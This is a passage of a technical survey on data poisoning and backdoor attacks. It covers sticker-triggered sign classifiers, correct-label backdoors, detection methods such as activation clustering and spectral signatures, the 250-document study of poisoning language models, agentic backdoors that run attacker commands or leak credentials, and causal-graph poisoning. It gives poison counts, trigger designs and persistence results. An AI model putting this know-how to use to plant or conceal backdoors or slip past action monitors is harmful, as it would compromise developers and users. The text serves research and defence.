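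A real network has no ready-made input for "sticker", so some of its neurons must learn to detect one. Gu and colleagues found evidence of this in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, where some filters in the first layer had become specialised for the trigger. In a sign classifier, they also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) that responded only when the sticker was present.

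The attacker needs few poisoned examples. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisoned images among 50,000 (0.15 per cent) were enough.

*Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats backdoors as spurious correlations planted by an attacker. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. For example, models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they see words like "nobody" or "never", because these words were common in the contradictory training examples. In a backdoor, the attacker makes the correlation unusually strong and can switch it on at will.

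This similarity makes it hard to define a backdoor by looking only at the model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that act like triggers in networks nobody had poisoned. An auditor who finds such a pattern therefore has evidence of a weakness, but not necessarily of an attack.

### What survived retraining for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also considered a user who downloads the US sign classifier and adapts it to Swedish signs, which they sorted into five classes. The user keeps the convolutional layers and retrains the remaining layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The results were:

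| US model the user started from | Accuracy on Swedish signs | Accuracy with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The sticker reduced the adapted model's accuracy by 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for the clean one. The backdoor still caused errors after adaptation, but the attacker could no longer choose the model's answer because the new model has different classes and a new output layer.

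The sticker neurons survived because they are in the layers that the user kept. Retraining does little to suppress their effect because the update to a weight is proportional to the activity of the neuron that feeds it, and these neurons are nearly inactive on clean Swedish signs. The new weights attached to them therefore stay close to their random starting values. When a sticker appears, the neurons become active, and their output passes through these nearly random weights and disturbs the prediction.

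To strengthen the attack, Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into the sticker neurons before the user downloaded the model. This is weight poisoning, because it changes the parameters directly. It also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which suggests that the neurons were somewhat active even without the sticker. The abstract of *BadNets* reports that the backdoor survives retraining and causes a 25 per cent drop in accuracy, but that figure matches the version with these weights multiplied by 20. The experiments did not test retraining all the layers, which would also have changed the sticker neurons.

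### A backdoor with correct labels

An attacker who supplies data to an honest developer, instead of training the model, risks the developer noticing false labels. Even crude software can help find them. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to look for suspicious labels among 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images whose labels fit the classifier's predictions worst included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 random images would include fewer than one on average.

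Tsipras and colleagues found that the attack hardly works if the attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class. Even when they added it to a quarter of the images in that class, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes.

In the two-weight classifier, training pushes *b* upwards by 1 − *p* for each poisoned image, where *p* is the probability the classifier already gives to the label. For a stop sign falsely labelled "speed limit", the push is 0.98. For a real speed-limit sign with a sticker, it is 0.018, about 55 times weaker, because the classifier gets the answer right without the sticker.

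Tsipras and colleagues solved this by making the correctly labelled images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other changed the pixels slightly to raise the error of a separately trained network as much as possible. In the two-weight example, the changes might lower *u* for a speed-limit sign from 1 to −0.5. The score is then −2 and the push on *b* rises to 0.88, although a person still sees a speed-limit sign.

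With the pixel method, 75 poisoned images gave a success rate above 50 per cent for half of the classes. The network's accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change unless every image in the chosen class had the trigger. In that case, the network relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every image in that class without it.

The training loss supports this explanation. Tsipras and colleagues found that the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger but stayed high throughout training without it, so the network never learned to recognise these images by their ordinary features. A little random noise similarly made the attack stronger, but a lot made it weaker, presumably because the network learned to follow the trigger only when little else was visible, and not when it appeared on a clear picture of something else.

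The attack also has to work when developers flip and crop images at random during training, a common practice that can move a trigger or cut it off. This made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but putting a copy in all four corners worked even better than it did on unaltered images. The attacker can also make the trigger faint in the training images and use a bold version on the trained model. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20 per cent of the time, the bold one worked almost every time. This version needed at least 300 poisoned images, or 0.6 per cent of the training set.

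Unlike BadNets, this attack changes only inputs, so it is feature poisoning as well as a backdoor. Backdoors with correct labels generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than those with false labels, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Exceptions include *Narcissus* (2022), which needed to alter only 0.05 per cent of the training set and required examples from the chosen class, but not the rest of the data.

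### Two groups of images under one label

A developer who has the training data can look for poison in the way the trained network represents it. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the fact that a poisoned class contains two kinds of image. The network classifies real speed-limit signs by their own features, but it classifies poisoned stop signs by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. Their method works as follows:

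1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activity of its last hidden layer for every training image.
3. For each class, reduce these records to about ten numbers per image.
4. Split the images in each class into the two groups that fit best.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poison.

The last step is necessary because the algorithm always produces two groups, even in a clean class. Their relative size is one clue, because clean classes split fairly evenly, or at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85 to 15. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without one group and then use it to classify that group. If it classifies most of the images labelled as speed-limit signs in that group as stop signs, they are probably poison.

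The method perfectly separated clean images of traffic signs from those poisoned with a Post-it-like trigger when 15 or 33 per cent of a class was poisoned. It did equally well on film reviews, where the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of positive reviews labelled "negative". Chen and colleagues could then repair the model by correcting the labels and training it a little longer. For handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the whole dataset.

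### The direction in which a class varies most

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine each class separately, but give every image a score instead of dividing the class in two. Let *R*(*x*) be the network's internal representation of image *x*, and let *R̄* be the average for its class. The defender finds the direction *v* in which the representations in that class vary most, and calculates

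$$\tau(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. The method works because training amplifies the trigger, which is a strong clue to the label. The poisoned images end up far from the others in the network's learned representation, so the images vary most along the direction that separates the two groups. Tran and colleagues found no such separation in the raw pixels.

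Suppose 90 clean images are at 0 along this line and 10 poisoned ones are at 10. The average is 1, so the clean images score 1 and the poisoned ones score 81. In practice the images in each group are spread out, so the gap between the groups has to be large enough to stand out. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates them reliably if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

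where the μs are the group averages, σ² limits the variance within each group in any direction, and ε is the share of the class that is poisoned. At 10 per cent poison, the groups must be about 7.7σ apart. At 1 per cent they must be about 24.5σ apart, so the guarantee weakens as the attacker uses less poison. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the method may still work when it fails.

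Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small trigger, to one class. In most cases the method removed all or nearly all of them. In the worst case they show, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but after retraining the attack's success rate fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent. A clean network made the same mistake 1.2 per cent of the time.

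The defender has to guess the largest number of poisoned images an attacker might have added. The algorithm then removes 1.5 times that number from every class, because the defender does not know which class is poisoned. If the guess is 500, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. This did not noticeably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could do more harm in a dataset where some important examples are rare.

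### Where these two methods fail

Both methods depend on the poison being a distinct minority of its class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) combines them and reports a test in which they failed. With 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, clustering found no poison. The spectral score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

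At that rate, poison made up half of the target class. The clustering method in this study flagged only a minority group, so it flagged neither group when the two were equal in size. The earlier arithmetic may explain the spectral result. If 50 images are at 0 and 50 are at 10, the average is 5 and every image gets the same score, 25. Counting the images in each class or looking at a few of them would easily reveal this much poison, so the failure is a reason to use several checks together.

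Subtle attacks are a more serious problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates the groups poorly when the trigger is as small as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. Some attacks with correct labels leave the trigger out of the training images. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* explains that the attacker instead alters ordinary images of the chosen class so that their features resemble those of images with the trigger, much as in feature collision.

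*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures defence against this method. The poisoned class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defender knew which class it was and removed 135 of its images. In most of the tests, none of the removed images were poisoned, though random removal would have caught about 17. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* still says that mislabelled poison is often the easiest kind for such filters to detect.

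### Counting words and labels

In text, a defender can look for the trigger without training a network. If a word has nothing to do with the label, the examples containing it should have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. He and colleagues measure the difference with a *z*-score:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of all examples with a given label, *p̂* is the share among examples that contain the word, and *n* is the number of those examples. Suppose half of the reviews in a dataset are negative, and a word occurs in 50 reviews, all negative. Then *z* = 0.5/(0.5/√50) ≈ 7.1. A word unrelated to the label would almost never score that high by chance.

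But many legitimate words are also related to the label, so the defender cannot remove every word with a surprising score. If "terrible" occurs in 400 reviews and 90 per cent of them are negative, its score is 16. He et al. therefore look for extreme outliers, around 18 standard deviations or more from the average *z*-score in the dataset. If the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a word that occurs only in negative reviews reaches that threshold after 324 occurrences, and the word with a score of 7.1 would not be flagged.

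He and colleagues tested the method on SST-2, a dataset of 67,349 training examples for judging whether a text is positive or negative. They poisoned 20 per cent of them in three ways: by inserting rare words, by inserting a whole sentence, or by rewriting the text with an unusual grammatical structure. Their combined filter also counts grammatical structures. The attack success rates after each defence were:

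| Trigger | No defence | Spectral method | Clustering | Word and grammar counts | Model never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Unusual grammar | 95.9% | 94.7% | 24.6% | 29.7% | 16.9% |

Counting reduced the success rate of the inserted words and sentences almost to the level of a clean model, and accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent. But the combined filter also discarded 17 to 27 per cent of the clean examples. Counting words alone discarded almost no clean examples when the trigger was a rare word, but about a quarter when it was a sentence, probably because the sentence contained common words.

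An attack can succeed even when a defence finds most of the poisoned examples. In a separate measurement, clustering identified more than 97 per cent of the examples with an inserted sentence, but the attack succeeded every time. Counting failed in the same way on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes. The combined filter found about 93 per cent of the examples with unusual grammar, but roughly 1,500 remained and the attack succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time. DAN, a method that compares examples with a trusted clean set, reduced the same attack's success rate to 5.8 per cent.

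Word counting is also less effective on SST-2 when the poisoning rate is lower. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned through unusual grammar, it missed 17 per cent of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success rate from about 76 to 38 per cent. On another dataset, QNLI, it missed almost none at the same poisoning rate, while clustering missed 99 per cent.

The defender also has to count the right feature. He and colleagues did not test triggers based on writing style, and a word count would probably miss them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes text attacks in which the poisoned training examples do not contain the trigger words. Counting is also harder to apply to text generators, because their training text usually has no class labels to compare the counts with.

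### Checking a model without its training data

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and word counts all need the training data, but the customer in the BadNets case has only clean images and the finished network. For each class, the customer can instead search for a possible trigger, a small change that makes the network assign many different images to that class. If such a change is unusually easy to find for one class, a backdoor may target that class.

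*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers built from CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The auditor searches using unrelated images and doesn't need the original data. In one test, the method distinguished clean models from poisoned ones for all three triggers, even though the backdoor was in the main image network rather than the part the method was designed to check. Two older trigger-reconstruction methods took six and eight hours and were less accurate.

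*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains why such detectors miss some backdoors and falsely flag some clean classes. A small amount of poison can plant a working backdoor that leaves only a weak trace in the weights. Some clean classes also look suspicious because their normal features are so distinctive. For instance, adding stripes to images may make a clean model classify many of them as zebras. The paper proposes suppressing each class's normal features during the search. A clean class should then lose most of its suspicion score, while a poisoned class should keep the part that comes from the trigger.

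Detectors of this kind also need a threshold, which auditors usually set by testing models they believe to be clean. The threshold can be wrong if those models differ from the one under inspection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), which studies language models, reports a weight-based test that flagged every backdoor tried, but also two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A customer who does not know how the contractor trained a sign classifier might not be able to tell whether an unusual score came from a backdoor or from different training settings.

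## A backdoor in language models from 250 documents

Large language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich. Researchers who studied poisoning at this stage had previously assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it.

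In the main experiment, the researchers planted a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish whenever the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who puts the phrase on certain websites, making a model unusable when it retrieves text from them.

### Seventy-two models and three poison counts

In pretraining, a model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict the next one. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use a given amount of computation well. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset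 size, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with a short extract from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger phrase and a long run of random text. Because random text is unpredictable, a model trained on these documents learns to spread its probability over many tokens after the trigger. When the trigger later appears in a prompt, the model samples from this spread and produces gibberish.

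To measure this, the team used perplexity, which for a text of *T* tokens is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t)\Big)$$

where *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of token *x<sub>t</sub>* given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, and if every token had a probability of 1/400, it would be 400. The models continued 300 clean extracts, once with the trigger at the end and once without it. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text is noticeably worse.

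Training on 100 poisoned documents never produced a working backdoor. With 250 or 500, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. In the 250-document runs, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor, with a rise of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. Poison made up a larger share of its training data than of any other model's, so its backdoor would have been the strongest if strength depended on that share. The team tested no counts between 100 and 250, so the minimum may be well below 250. In the two largest models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

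### The same count as a shrinking share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Dividing by the size of each standard dataset gives:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Training tokens per poisoned document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million |
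| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion |

The poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of about 22 from the smallest dataset to the largest, yet the attack works at every size. If the attack needed the same share of the largest dataset as of the smallest, an attacker would have to write about 5,400 documents instead of 250. If it needed 0.1 per cent, as was previously assumed, the attacker would have to write about 155,000. A poisoning rate is therefore a poor measure of how hard this attack is unless the size of the dataset is also given.

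The larger models in this comparison also had more training data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the dilution of the poisoned documents. Runs that kept model size fixed and used half, equal to or twice the standard amount of data help to separate the two effects. Perplexity rose after roughly the same number of poisoned documents in each case, so dilution mattered little, at least over this fourfold range.

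The team found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate versions. It took about the same amount of poisoned data whether the poisoning began a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through or near the end. Packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each less effective, and the team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

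A likely reason why clean text dilutes the poison so little is that it never contains the trigger. As with the sticker on the stop sign, no clean example pushes back against what the model learns about it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a related question exactly, for a model with a single neuron. They calculated how strong a trigger has to be, α, if the attacker poisons a share π of one class:

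$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{(fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{(learned features)}$$

With a hundredth of the poison, a model with fixed features needs a trigger 10 times as strong, while one that learns its own features needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong. Feature learning explains at most part of the result, though. Even a model that learns its own features would need a trigger 2.2 times as strong after a 22-fold drop in the share of poison, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger phrase throughout.

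### Useless with the trigger, normal without it

When triggered, most backdoored models still give an answer that is useful to the attacker, as the altered street-sign classifier does. A model with a denial-of-service backdoor gives no usable answer to triggered prompts. This is not an availability attack under NIST's current definition, because the model still works on inputs without the trigger.

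Accuracy monitoring misses this backdoor, like others, because ordinary benchmarks do not contain the trigger phrase. In the main experiment, perplexity without the trigger stayed low throughout training. The Pythia model with the German backdoor scored within one percentage point of the clean version on all eight benchmarks the team tried.

An attacker who wants to make a large model worse in general, rather than plant a backdoor, still has to control a meaningful share of its training data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text, using larger shares than backdoor studies do, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The rise was roughly *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* depended on the model and the length of training. If *a* were 1, a fixed number of corrupted documents would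 do about 22 times less general damage to the 13-billion-parameter model than to the smallest one.

Users notice gibberish at once, which is a drawback for the attacker. The operator would then know that something was wrong, but would still have to find which phrase in a long prompt caused it.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model they fine-tuned through the company's public service, but it took more poisoned data for the harmful requests.

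For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time once there were between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The team fitted an equation to these results, where *n* is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80 per cent, this equation gives 32 poisoned examples at *n* = 1,000 and 37 at *n* = 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the measured ones, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other equations would fit. The equation still illustrates what "near-constant" means, because a hundred times as much data raises the required count by about a sixth.

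The number of examples needed depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. Reducing the rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80 per cent success from 20 to 90.

Fine-tuning can also hide the poison's effect on capability. Llama's accuracy on an easy set of science questions fell from 95 per cent to 75 per cent after poisoned fine-tuning and to 50 per cent after fine-tuning without poison, so the fine-tuning data rather than the poison caused the drop. The test had only 100 questions.

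### What further training removes

Developers usually train a model on more data after the poisoned documents, which may weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to pretrain the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. In one test, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further reduction took much more training than the last. Right after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Clean training soon corrected this, so the backdoor still worked but was harder to find by accident.

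Fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poison came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero. The team also simulated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples so well.

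According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that denial-of-service backdoors persisted through later training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. This may be because normal safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but not what to write after a meaningless phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their own gibberish backdoor survives realistic safety training.

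Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested persistence more fully. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. Then they used only clean data to train each model to work as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained that command.

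When the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0 per cent of prompts after instruction training and 92.7 per cent after two more training stages. The final success rates for the two smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. All three had the same amount of data, so the difference was due to model size alone. With a rare string as the trigger, the final success rate was only 10.5 per cent even for the largest model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

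### Whether 250 is enough for anything worse

Making a model produce gibberish is a simple, low-stakes goal. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues, for the same reason, that the result does not prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

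The later experiments support this objection. Hu and colleagues' standard attack used about 500,000 short documents. With 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish attack, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 20.0 per cent for the full amount in a comparable run. Each figure comes from a single training run, and 50,000 documents did slightly worse than 2,500, so the results for the smaller amounts are mostly noise.

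Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found another high threshold when they fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when almost half of the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the 250-document study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the results also depended on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent.

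The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2 per cent of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Souly and colleagues would not have seen this in their fine-tuning tests, because they always included at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones.

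Even when the number and share of poisoned examples are fixed, an attack's success depends on which examples are used. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, trigger, clean data and number of poisoned examples the same, and changed only which examples went into the poison set. Success rates ranged from 3 to 80 per cent. An attacker who chooses examples carefully may therefore need fewer than tests with random ones suggest.

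Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an unusual way to poison a model. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers, and a second model was trained on those lists in conversations with a user called Michael. When the training data also contained clean lists for users with other names, the second model began to answer Michael in German. Without the clean lists, it never did, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German in at most 4 per cent of answers.

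The other open question is whether the finding holds for larger models. No published study seems to have repeated the pretraining experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. The best evidence on larger models comes from fine-tuning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour from less exposure, although one family, Gemma-2, seemed to show the reverse. These results and those of Hu and colleagues give no reason to expect that size alone will protect a model.

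### Filtering documents and checking actions

Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who worked on the study, wrote that an attacker could fairly easily create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles, The Independent reported. Getting the articles into a training set may be harder, partly because pages full of random text are conspicuous. The researchers put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether such pages would get past Wikipedia's editors or a developer's filters.

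Anthropic argues that access to the training data was always the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. The study did not test a single long page, which might work less well than many short ones if it matters that the poison appears in separate training steps. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than other attacks, because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model.

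A filter could miss some poisoned documents and still stop the gibberish attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, so removing 150 of 250 should be enough. But if an attacker plants 2,500, the filter must catch 96 per cent of them. Filtering is harder still against Hu and colleagues' best attack, which used ordinary prose with no random text.

They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it carries them out. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this. A small classifier screens every command and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model that reads the conversation. In a test, the monitor caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the test does not show how many different attacks it would catch.

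Someone with the model's weights can also sample its answers with extra randomness, which sometimes makes a hidden command appear without the trigger. A model-sharing site could train a clean version the same way and compare the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues found that both methods detected their backdoor, while standard alignment benchmarks did not. For a gibberish backdoor, an operator could measure the perplexity of live answers and repeat any failed request without the retrieved web text. This would restore the service if the trigger was in that text, but leave the backdoor in the model.

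## Causal poisoning of learned graphs and estimated effects

Causal poisoning makes an algorithm find a false cause, miss a real one or misjudge the size of an effect. Researchers have attacked two outputs of causal analysis, the causal graph and the treatment effect. The causal graph is a diagram of which variables affect which. The treatment effect is the average difference that a drug, policy or other intervention makes to an outcome.

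### How an algorithm infers a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings rain, so the graph has arrows from pressure to the barometer and from pressure to rain. The barometer and rain are correlated, but there is no arrow between them. Among days with the same pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help predict rain. Statisticians call the two variables independent given pressure.

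The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works backwards from such independences:

1. Test each pair of variables for dependence, both alone and with other variables held fixed.
2. Link the pairs that remain dependent in every test.
3. Find the colliders, where two unlinked variables both point to a third.
4. Work out which other directions follow from these.
5. Choose the remaining directions at random, without creating a cycle or a new collider.

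Colliders provide most of the evidence about direction. Tuberculosis and lung cancer can both cause a shadow on a chest X-ray, which makes the shadow a collider. The two diseases may be independent in the whole population, but among people with a shadow, someone without tuberculosis is more likely to have cancer. This pattern appears only when both arrows point towards the shadow. Without a collider, a chain from A through B to C fits the data just as well as the reverse chain.

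Everything therefore depends on the independence tests. A common one, the chi-squared test, compares the observed number of records *O* in each combination of values with the number *E* expected if the variables were independent:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}$$

For two yes/no variables, a χ² above 3.84 counts as dependence at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have one rare condition, 100 have another, and one patient has both. That is exactly the number expected under independence, so χ² is 0. If an attacker adds three false records of patients with both conditions, equal to 0.03 per cent of the data, the number with both rises to four, while about one is expected under independence. χ² is then 8.3, which counts as dependence.

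### A few records that change the graph

In *Adversarial data poisoning attacks against the PC learning algorithm*, Alsuwat et al. (2019) asked how few additions, deletions or substitutions in the data would make the algorithm produce a graph the attacker chose, such as the true graph with one link removed, added or reversed.

The same researchers tested such attacks on the Chest Clinic network, a small textbook model of lung disease. They simulated 10,000 patient records from it and counted how many they had to add or change:

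| Change to the learned graph | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Remove the link between visiting Asia and tuberculosis | 3 changed |
| Link visiting Asia to "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 3 added |
| Link tuberculosis to lung cancer, which destroys a collider | 8 added |
| Link bronchitis to lung cancer | 13 added |
| Link smoking to "tuberculosis or lung cancer" | 40 added |
| Link smoking to shortness of breath | 74 added |
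| Remove the link between smoking and lung cancer | 114 changed |

Links that involve rare events are the easiest to break, because they depend on few records. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 patients have been to Asia and 5 of them have tuberculosis, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else. The test gives a χ² of 15.4, so the algorithm finds a link. If the attacker changes two of the five travellers to "no tuberculosis", χ² falls to 3.92, just above the threshold. Changing a third lowers it to 0.99, and the link disappears.

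The choice of false records matters as much as their number. To link smoking to shortness of breath, the researchers needed 74 false records of smokers who were short of breath, but 1,701 of people who neither smoked nor had trouble breathing. Each false record has the most effect when it adds to a combination whose count already differs most from the count expected if the variables were independent.

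They also combined two changes to make the algorithm conclude that smoking causes shortness of breath but not lung cancer. This required changing 114 records and adding 74, less than 2 per cent of the data. Any doctor would reject that graph, but an analyst studying a new disease or an unfamiliar industrial process might not know enough to spot a similar error.

The conditions behind these numbers favoured the attacker, who could see all the data and knew which algorithm the analyst would use. The network is small and the records were simulated. Even without poisoning, the algorithm did not fully recover the network that generated the data, so an analyst would already have had reason to doubt some of the links it found.

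*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in the Context of Bayesian Networks* proposes a two-layer defence. The first layer treats new data as potentially malicious if adding it changes the learned graph, much as Reject On Negative Impact discards emails that make a spam filter worse. An attacker could avoid this check by adding poisoned data a little at a time, so the second layer looks for observations that conflict with the original model. Both layers need an original model that the defender can trust. They may also flag honest data when the world has changed, for example when a new treatment weakens the link between a disease and its symptoms.

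### Creating a correlation by withholding true records

Koyuncu and colleagues use the name adversarial missingness for their attacks that withhold true data, which work even if the source signs its records.

Take two independent yes/no variables, A and B, with 100 records for each combination. The attacker withholds half of the records in which the two disagree:

| A | B | True records | Records passed on |
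|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 50 |
| No | No | 100 | 100 |

The correlation was 0 in the full data. In the records passed on, it is

$$\frac{100 \times 100 - 50 \times 50}{150 \times 150} = 0.33$$

and χ² is 33, far above the threshold. The analyst would link two variables that have nothing to do with each other. A and B are each still "yes" half of the time, so checking one variable at a time reveals nothing.

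The attacker can work out which records to keep for any false distribution. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of a record *x* and *q*(*x*) the probability it should appear to have. The attacker keeps the record with probability

$$\frac{q(x)/p(x)}{\max_{x'}\, q(x')/p(x')}$$

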